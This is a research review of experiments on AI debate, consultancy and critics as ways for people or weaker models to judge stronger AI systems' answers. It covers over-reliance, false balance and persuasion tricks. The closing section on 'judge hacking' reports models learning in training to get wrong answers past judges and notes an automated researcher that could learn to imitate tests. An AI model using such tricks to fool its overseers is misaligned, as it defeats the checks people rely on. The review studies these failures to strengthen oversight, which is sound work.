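A change in average accuracy is the share of judgments that move from wrong to right minus the share that move from right to wrong, so it can be small even when many judges change their answers. In the consultancies of Carro and colleagues, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but 42.5% of the judges changed their answer.

The table gives both moves as shares of all judgments. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges changed their answer in either direction, and the figure for each move is calculated from that total and the change in accuracy.

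| Study and judges | Format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Debate | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Consultancy | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Consultancy | 22.5% | 20.0% |

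Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy corrected almost exactly the same share of judgments, but consultancy led judges to abandon a right answer more than twice as often as debate did (p < 0.01). Among sceptics this difference was smaller, and the overall pattern of switches did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.39).

Rahman and colleagues also recorded whether each consultant was right, which helps explain the harm. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer gave in 60.5% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 39.1% for sceptics in the same position.

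Switching from a right answer to a wrong one is a form of over-reliance that researchers can count. Average accuracy can hide these switches when the same explainer also corrects other people's mistakes, but those corrections don't help a research lead who makes a single decision.

### Confidence, discussion and votes

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people became more confident whether or not they became more accurate. Average confidence rose more after a consultancy (from 57.4 to 73.4) than after a debate (from 58.2 to 67.9), even though consultancy did not improve accuracy.

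Answers given with high confidence after a debate were more likely to be right. In the main debate group and the group discussions combined, 61.3% of all post-debate answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the answers. In the hidden-story experiment of Khan and colleagues, 94% of answers with confidence of at least 75 were right. People who were less confident before a debate seemed to gain about four points more from it, but that difference was not significant.

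Discussing the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. In one condition, people answered alone, then discussed the claim in small groups in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another, each person joined a discussion with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant, and confidence again rose by about five points.

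Voting without discussion seemed to work better. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each voter's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for human judges (p = .028 for both rises). But the weighting made little difference, since the two final figures differ by only two groups out of 72.

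There is a mathematical reason to expect a benefit from voting. If three people are each right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.6$ this gives about 65%, close to what the groups achieved. For $p = 0.4$ it gives about 35%, so voting lowers accuracy when most voters are likely to be wrong. Under weighted voting, groups where most members started with the right general belief ended at 86.1%, compared with 44.4% for groups where most started with the wrong one.

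The research lead could ask two colleagues to read the briefing separately and vote before anyone discusses it. This would take little effort, but colleagues who all hope the method works may make the same mistake.

### AI models as judges

If debate works for people, the lead might want to hand the judging to another AI model. Rahman and colleagues got encouraging results using GPT-4o as the judge. They gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant, and the debaters knew this profile too. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

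Carro and colleagues also tested more recent models and found mixed results. All their AI judges were weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates (p = .044), but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly. Three small open models all became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Gemma-3-4B largely favoured whichever argument came first. After a debate, it was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when that side came second.

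Most of these models already answered correctly without a debate, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed AI judges to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. With the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, still far below the 44.4% reached by human judges who started with a wrong belief. The comparison is imperfect because the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if they met strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction.

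Panels of AI judges did not reliably fix this. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Panels of seven judges running on different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, but Carro and colleagues had also given those judges different personas, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement.

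### Correcting a view someone already holds

The two studies agree most closely when judges who started out wrong are counted separately from those who started out right. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate corrected about 45% of wrong first answers and consultancy about 46%, but debate overturned about 15% of right first answers and consultancy about 31%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and consultancy 41%, while debate overturned 11% of right answers and consultancy 44%. Compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, debate mainly helps people keep right answers and does not correct more wrong ones.

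Strongly held mistakes were harder to correct. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected judges who began with a wrong answer 61.5% of the time when their confidence was below 40, but only 33.3% of the time when it was 70 or more. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident mistakes, though the difference between formats was not significant. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, a large gain that still left most of them wrong.

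Debate can also make it harder to correct a judge who starts out wrong, because one debater always defends the judge's mistake. In the COVID-19 study, when a single consultant happened to be right and the judge had started out wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer 74.7% of the time.

Neither study tested a person in quite the position of the research lead, who has both an opinion about the exact question and a stake in the answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the judges had strong views about COVID-19, but those views barely predicted their answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a wrong general belief often led to a wrong answer, but few people have much at stake in whether supersonic aircraft exist. Both studies suggest that an opposing briefing will usually leave a justified doubt in place, but they give less reason to expect that it will remove a mistaken hope.

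## Is hearing both sides better than one AI adviser that is usually right?

Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparing it with consultancy, where the single AI adviser is right only half the time. A research lead who doesn't commission an opposing briefing would instead get an ordinary explanation from the AI system that did the work, which might be right 80% or 95% of the time. A person who hears both sides can easily do better than one who hears only a consultant, and still be right less often than that AI system.

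### Why researchers make the consultant wrong so often

Carro and colleagues were still assigning the consultant's answer in October 2026. One practical reason to do so, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, is that an even split between right and wrong advice lets researchers study both with equal precision. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, people could over-rely on it in only about five of every 100 judgments.

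The main defence of consultancy is that it models the worst case of training on people's ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, a persuasive wrong answer is rated as highly as a persuasive right one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses consultancy this way, to test whether a supervisor can evaluate arguments without criticism or competing claims. The lead would learn little about such a model from a good record on easy questions, because people would have caught its mistakes there.

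The adviser may also be less reliable than usual on the questions that reach the lead, because picking the top score partly selects for luck.

Still, assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss is a crude way to represent a persuasive model. Elasky and colleagues argue that it can make consultancy artificially weak, since the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would not endorse. In 2023, human judges could often tell that GPT-4 was wrong when it had to defend a wrong answer. A model may give fewer signs of error when it would have chosen the wrong answer itself. Consultancy therefore exaggerates how often an ordinary adviser is wrong, but it may understate how convincing the adviser's mistakes are.

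Recchia and colleagues describe a stronger baseline called *open consultancy*, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024. The model chooses which answer to defend, and its developers train it to defend that answer convincingly. Later researchers have mostly let the model choose without training it to be convincing, which makes the baseline weaker than Roger intended.

### One explanation, two explanations or the sources

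In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared hearing both sides with hearing from one AI adviser that was usually right. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and gave each 20 claims to mark as true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half of the claims were true.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages picked out by a search program. The third read a short explanation of whether the claim was true, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been given the same passages. The fourth got both the passages and the explanation. The fifth read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no verdict from the model.

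Accuracy was 59% without help, 74% with one explanation and 73% with the passages. The explanation was much quicker to use, at about 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the passages. But the 74% is an average, and accuracy differed greatly between claims that the explanation got right and those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
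|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were 14 points less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't noticing the difference. Showing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% (p = 0.009) on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008) on claims where it was right. People were not significantly more accurate with both sides than with the passages on either kind of claim.

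The single explanations were right for 78% of the claims, so anyone who simply copied the model's verdict would have been right 78% of the time. Weighting the last row of the table by that rate gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for people who saw both sides. The same calculation gives 76% for people who saw one explanation, slightly above the 74% that Si and colleagues measured, so these calculated figures are approximate.

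Some of the two-sided explanations were poor. One true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5 Turbo argued against it by counting proposed future missions as visits and by claiming that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". In other cases it defended the same answer twice, despite being told to argue both sides. According to people's notes on their decisions, they chose an answer that both explanations supported 26.9% of the time. A better model would rarely make such revealing mistakes, so readers would lose a useful clue, but they would presumably also get better arguments for the right side.

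### How reliable must the adviser be?

The two-sided format helps when the adviser is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the better choice depends on how often the adviser is right. Call that probability $p$. Let $a_1$ be people's accuracy with one explanation when the adviser is right, and $b_1$ their accuracy when it is wrong. Let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the corresponding figures with both sides. Overall accuracy is then

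$$A_1 = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,b_1, \qquad A_2 = p\,a_2 + (1-p)\,b_2$$

Both sides do better when the gain on wrong advice outweighs the loss on right advice, or $(1-p)(b_2-b_1) > p\,(a_1-a_2)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p < \frac{b_2-b_1}{(a_1-a_2)+(b_2-b_1)}$$

With Si and colleagues' figures, the gain is $0.56-0.35=0.21$ and the loss is $0.87-0.73=0.14$, so the break-even point is $0.21/(0.21+0.14)=0.60$. The next table shows the same calculation for advisers of different quality.

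| How often the adviser is right | One explanation | Both sides | Passages | Copying the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 60% |
| 78% | 75.6% | 69.3% | 73.5% | 78% |
| 95% | 84.4% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 95% |

In the top row, the adviser is right half the time, as in a consultancy, and people do better hearing both sides. With the adviser that people actually had, the same data show them doing better with a single explanation. An experiment whose adviser is wrong half the time can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one with a realistic adviser, even if people respond to the arguments in the same way.

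The break-even point of 60% is very uncertain, because each group had only 16 people. A rough calculation from the spread of their scores gives a 95% interval from about 35% to 85%. The six-point advantage of one explanation at 78% could also be due to chance.

Better advocates should raise the break-even point. In the 2023 experiment with human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates, 74% of consultancies, and 60% of the consultancies that defended a wrong answer. If half the consultants defended the right answer, judges must have been right in about 88% of those cases. A consultant would then need to defend the right answer about 86% of the time for judges to be as accurate as they were in debates. Those judges could not read the story and had skilled advocates to bring out the evidence, whereas participants in the fact-checking study read two paragraphs by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

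The formula also treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but they probably aren't. People who learn that an adviser is right 95% of the time will follow it more often, which raises $a_1$ and lowers $b_1$. A better adviser's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

Average accuracy may be the wrong target for the research lead anyway. Suppose the automated researcher always claims that its method works, so that $p$ is the share of those claims that hold up. If the lead wrongly believes it, a useless method goes into the next model. If the lead wrongly doubts it, the company loses a good method or pays for another test. If the first mistake costs $k$ times as much as the second, the condition for preferring both sides becomes

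$$p < \frac{k\,(b_2-b_1)}{(a_1-a_2)+k\,(b_2-b_1)}$$

For $k=3$, the break-even point rises from 60% to about 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations are 78% reliable, so hearing both sides is better once $k$ exceeds about 2.4. $k$ could easily be that high for an approval that is hard to reverse.

However, the lead would need to know $p$, and could estimate it by rerunning a sample of earlier results. If 12 of 20 held up, the estimate would be 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A sample that small would often fail to show whether $p$ is above or below the break-even point.

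### Telling people that the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone first answered alone. Half then read arguments by GPT-4 for both possible answers. Finally, everyone questioned an adviser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for as long as they liked and answered again. The adviser's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct.

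People who had read both arguments ended at 73%, compared with 69% for those who had only the conversation. The planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved (p = 0.43). Neither group beat the model's 75%, and the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003).

As in the fact-checking study, reading both sides helped when the model was wrong (p < .001), but here the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. This may be because these participants could still ask the model which answer it favoured, whereas people who read both sides in the fact-checking study never saw a verdict. If the result held up, there would be no break-even point, because people who read both sides would never do worse than those with a single adviser. However, the result comes from an unplanned analysis, and the models are from 2023.

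Reading both arguments also made people less deferential. Recchia and colleagues measured, in log-odds, how far people moved towards the model's answer. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability a person gives that answer. The average move was 1.07 with both arguments and 1.60 without. Someone who starts at 50% and learns the opinion of an adviser that is right 75% of the time should move to 75%, a change of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. On average, people who read both arguments gave the model's answer about as much weight as its accuracy justified, while the others gave it too much.

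Confidence was nevertheless a worse guide to accuracy among people who had the arguments than among those who did not (p = 0.006). Those without the arguments usually deferred with high confidence to a model that was usually right, which gives a good score on this measure. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not happen with a less reliable model.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using models up to Gemini 1.5 Pro and letting the adviser choose its own answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, adding an opponent gave no consistent advantage overall. The opponent made the judges more accurate when the adviser was wrong but less accurate when the adviser was right, the same trade-off Si and colleagues found in people.

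People may not improve on a good adviser even when they research its answers carefully. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answers online. The final answers of those who received only the model's answer were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

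If only accuracy on familiar questions mattered, the lead should probably accept the advice of a system with a long, verified record of being right. But a lead who always accepts it will never notice when the record no longer applies, for example because the automated researcher has learned to imitate the tests.

### Disagreement can cancel the advice

Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a simple text classifier. The classifier's explanation was a set of highlighted words, not a written argument. A *dissenting explanation* highlighted the words that led a second classifier, a small neural network, to the opposite prediction.

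The 178 participants, in four groups, all judged the same 20 reviews. The researchers had chosen reviews on which the two classifiers disagreed, and the first classifier was wrong on eight of them. They measured over-reliance as the share of those eight reviews on which a participant agreed with the first classifier.

People over-relied on the AI significantly less with the dissenting explanation than with one explanation alone (p < 0.001), but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. If accuracy stayed the same while people followed fewer wrong predictions, they must also have followed fewer right ones.

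Reingold and colleagues later gave the task to 45 people with no AI help. These people were right 61% of the time. To see how closely they matched the first classifier's predictions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often the two agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.115 for the unaided group and 0.34 for people who saw one explanation. With the dissenting explanation it fell back to about the unaided level. One participant described consulting the AI briefly and then deciding from the details of the review.

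So the second classifier cancelled the influence of the first, and people judged much as they would have without either. Their judgment was independent in a sense, but they had learned nothing that made it more accurate. Ignoring the first classifier didn't make them less accurate either, because it was right on only 60% of these reviews, about the same as an unaided person. If an adviser were right 95% of the time, people who ignored it would make many more mistakes than people who followed it.

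The source of the disagreement seemed to matter. Another group saw which words the first classifier alone counted for and against the prediction. They over-relied significantly more than people who saw two classifiers disagree (p = 0.009). This might be a reason to use separate models for the two sides of a briefing. But people who saw two classifiers disagree also learned that another model had reached the opposite prediction, which is itself evidence. An explainer's disagreement is not evidence if it was assigned that side.

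### False balance

When one case is much stronger than the other, giving both the same space can create *false balance*, the impression that the question is open. This may partly explain the fall from 87% to 73% in the fact-checking study. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave his true rank, fifth, in its case against the claim and repeated that he was third in its case for it. The two cases looked much alike to a reader who couldn't check them, and some people chose the wrong one.

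False balance may not explain the whole fall, however, because the two-sided readers were also not told which side the model favoured. Si and colleagues had no group that read both sides and was told the model's verdict, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

For the research lead, false balance would mean forgetting how reliable such results usually are. Suppose 95% of the automated researcher's reported successes hold up, which is odds of 19 to 1. The lead then reads a case against the new method, and a case this strong is twice as likely if the method does not work as if it does. The odds should fall to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%, which is still high enough to approve the method. A lead who treats every briefing as an even contest would give the arguments the same weight but start at 1 to 1 and end at 33%, which is too low to approve it.

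A briefing could reduce this risk by stating how often similar results have held up and which answer each model gave before being assigned a side. This would restore some of what a good single adviser provides, but the lead might then defer to that information, which is another reason for the lead to write down a first opinion beforehand.

Another remedy is to let the critic agree. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution and argue for it, while a critic decided for itself whether the solution was right. Because the critic could have agreed, its opposition is informative. They compared this format with open consultancy using five pairs of models, each with a weaker model as the judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual puzzles.

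The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs: Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. The share of wrong answers these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. They largely avoided the trade-off that people faced in the fact-checking study.

For gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B, and for Qwen3.5-35B judged by Qwen3-4B, the critic made no significant difference. Those critics were about as likely to be mistaken as a judge who saw only the solution. Their judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. A busy lead could also check less, assuming that the critic has already done it.

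A critic that is allowed to agree can also leave the judge with no objection to a bad answer, whereas an assigned opponent has to look for one every time. When these critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad answer.

### What does rebuttal add to two separate cases?

An opposing briefing without rebuttals would be shorter and cheaper. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much would be lost without them. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about the QuALITY stories, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts judged the arguments without seeing the stories. Besides debate and ordinary consultancy, they tried two ways of using a separate consultant for each answer.

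| Format | How the judge decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads one case, which is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Scores each of the two cases separately; the researchers average the scores | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads both cases together, though neither consultant has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Reads both cases, with replies to each other | 77% |

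Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's general tendency to believe whoever is talking. Suppose the judge assigns a 90% probability to the right answer after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and a 70% probability to the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. The second judgment leaves 30% for the right answer, so the average is $(0.9+0.3)/2 = 0.6$, and the judge's verdict is correct even though both consultants were convincing.

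Most of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate closes before either side replies to the other. Only the last two points could come from rebuttal, and they may instead come from training, because the researchers trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to persuade alone. In a separate test, the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which contain no replies, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters were failing to rebut each other in a meaningful way or the judge wasn't benefiting from the rebuttals.

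Two years later, Elasky and colleagues found a similar result with much stronger models, again using AI judges. In the three pairs where the critic helped, removing the exchanges after the critic's first message left the judge's verdict unchanged 94–99% of the time.

Having an opponent may matter more during training than in the transcript the judge reads. As Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, the debaters came to quote nearly twice as much in their speeches, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The consultants, trained without an opponent, quoted less, repeated themselves more and did not improve the judge's accuracy.

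The human studies described so far don't show whether rebuttals help, because none compared the same debates with and without them. A direct test would show all participants the same two opening cases but give the rebuttals to only half the participants. If accuracy without rebuttals were 75%, reliably detecting a five-point improvement would take about 1,100 independent judgments per group, and detecting a two-point improvement would take about 7,000.

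People might benefit more from rebuttals than AI judges do. A tired reader may need a reply to show where two long cases conflict, which an AI judge can find by comparing them line by line. In the research lead's briefing, for example, the attacker didn't explain why the held-out score was weaker evidence than it looked until a rebuttal.

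## How can the wrong side win?

In the experiments described so far, the wrong side won mostly because an advocate or a judge overlooked something. It can also win when everyone is paying attention. An advocate can present its case in a way that appeals to the judge for reasons unrelated to the evidence, or make an argument so long that nobody finds the mistake in it. Researchers have tested the first tactic on human judges, but what they know about the second comes mostly from theory.

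### Tricks of presentation in detective stories

Liu and colleagues based their debates on detective stories because a story has a known culprit and gives both debaters the same clues. In each of four stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. GPT-4.1 selected the clues and reasons for each side. The debaters laid out the facts, argued, and then rebutted each other. Under their instructions, they could interpret the facts in their favour but not make any up.

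The researchers produced one plain debate for each of four stories, then had one side's arguments and rebuttals rewritten with one of four techniques. They made two versions for every combination of story, technique and side, which brought the total to 68 debates, including the four plain ones.

| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
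| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point and weighed everything else against it | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as treating two options as the only ones | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Added another reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

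Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and chose the suspect they thought guilty. Across the four techniques combined, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). No technique had a significant effect by itself, and with about 75 people per technique, the intervals are too wide to rank them.

The techniques helped whichever side used them. People were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, because half of the manipulations favoured the correct accusation. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, accuracy was 60% when the right side used a technique and 43% when the wrong side did. The overall average therefore doesn't show the risk to a research lead who reads a single briefing, where the technique may help either side.

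In these debates, the researchers changed one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were, so the opponent could not respond to the technique, for example by objecting to a false choice or asking what a piece of jargon meant. The second explainer is there partly to expose such moves, and an opponent who could do so might well reduce the shift.

The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. (The six were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4.) The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would apply a similar selection many times over.

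Extra length had the largest estimated effect but is also the hardest to call a bias. The longer argument included an additional reason, so a reader who gave it more weight wasn't necessarily making a mistake. A briefing can avoid the problem by giving both explainers the same number of words and main points.

It may also matter who speaks last. In the plain debates, 71% of people sided with the debater who spoke first. When that debater used a technique, the figure was 67%, so the technique didn't help. When the second debater used one, support for the second debater rose from 29% to 50%. The second debater also gave the last rebuttal, which could explain the difference. But only 72 people read the plain debates, so the 71% and 29% figures are imprecise.

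### A clear case can start to look open

An accuracy of 51% is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues did not test people who had read the stories themselves, but the website 5-Minute Mystery records which suspects its readers voted guilty. The table below shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for the two suspects in each debate, alongside the accuracy of the 242 participants whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed.

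| Story | Suspect accused first in the debate | Culprit's share of website votes | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Culprit | 84% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | Culprit | 53% | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | Innocent suspect | 58% | 29% |
| Stolen trophy | Innocent suspect | 86% | 51% |

The comparison is loose because website readers probably like puzzles, they read the whole story, and they could vote on every suspect. Still, the gap for the trophy story is large. Few website readers blamed the innocent suspect, a wrestler who was on stage in front of the school when the thief struck, but about half of the participants did after a debate. This looks like false balance, since an advocate had to argue that the wrestler was guilty, however weak the case was.

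Liu and colleagues report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). However, the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The difference may only show that the briefcase and trophy stories made for harder debates.

### Did people notice?

Most people could not tell whether a debate contained a manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased debating, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also named the technique.

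People who correctly named the biased debater had followed that debater less often than others had (48% compared with 63%, p = .014). The question came after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case is more likely to call that debater biased, so the difference may not mean that noticing a trick protects people from it. Those who named the biased debater were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% compared with 51%).

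Being familiar with a technique did not help people resist it, and high confidence did not indicate accuracy. People who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

Basing a verdict on physical evidence looked more promising, but the results were mixed. In the necklace story, the culprit's high heels had left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 focused on the innocent colonel's large pockets, which showed only that he could have hidden a necklace. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. It would probably help the lead to ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist for assessing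 evidence, logic and replies, but they did not test one.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Current models can do much more in conversation than add jargon. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the other person rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation.

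Across the first two experiments, the models moved people's agreement about 13.9 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it 8.3 points in the first experiment. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

The models' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People also could not tell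 when a persuader was making things up, since their suspicions were almost uncorrelated with the share of false claims (r = 0.05).

These people heard from one persuader with no opponent, on policy questions that have no agreed right answer. The results are a reason to be wary of a single adviser with an agenda, but they do not show that two equally persuasive models would mislead a judge, because each model's skill can offset the other's.

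In the model that Liu and colleagues fitted to their data, a manipulation adds about 0.37 to the log-odds of the side that uses it. Suppose the evidence alone would make a judge 67% sure of the right answer. If only the wrong side uses a manipulation, the judge's confidence falls to 58%, and if only the right side does, it rises to 74%. If both sides do and the effects add, they cancel and the judge's confidence stays at 67%. In the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

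Even when both explainers are equally skilled, the wrong side can win if false claims take less work to make than to refute. Suppose each explainer has 100 words per turn. The wrong side makes five false claims of 20 words each, and each takes 50 words to refute. The other side can refute only two, so three go unanswered. A judge who counts claims, as the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments in effect did, will favour the side that made things up. A word limit alone doesn't fix this. It would help more to count only claims with a source that the judge or a program can check, because that makes false claims harder to make.

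Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading comes too late to help a lead who reads the briefings and decides the same afternoon.

### Judge hacking

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. Models can also learn tricks in training if those tricks win verdicts. *Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting weaknesses in the judge's reasoning, such as prior beliefs and biases.

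A model can learn little from a judge's random mistakes. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, no particular behaviour makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. But if those 5% all cite an impressive theorem, a model can learn to cite one every time, and the judge may soon accept most of its wrong answers.

Warning the judge may not stop a model from winning with wrong answers. In the version of their mathematics training without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, since the model might have invented the result. The model still learned to get wrong answers accepted. Adding a critic helped, but an opponent does not always prevent the problem. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, and that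 the debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to hack the judge.

The research lead isn't training anything, but the explainers were already trained. If that training used people's ratings, the explainers may have learned what readers find convincing, even if no one intended it.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Technical language may impress one juror and irritate another, so a debater has to find a trick that works on most of the jury.

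The important word is "diverse". *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's voting error. For $K$ judges who each err with probability $\epsilon$ and whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance is proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Dividing $K$ by the term in brackets gives the number of independent judges the panel is equivalent to. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than two. In the experiment, the best of ten three-judge panels was right only slightly more often than its best member, Phi-4 (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

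When most jurors are likely to be wrong, a larger jury does worse than a small one, as *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* explains. In the briefcase story, 29% of people chose correctly. If they had voted independently, about 20% of three-person juries and 7% of eleven-person juries would have been right. A diverse jury therefore protects against tricks that fool a minority of people, but training against juries rewards a debater for finding tricks that fool the majority.

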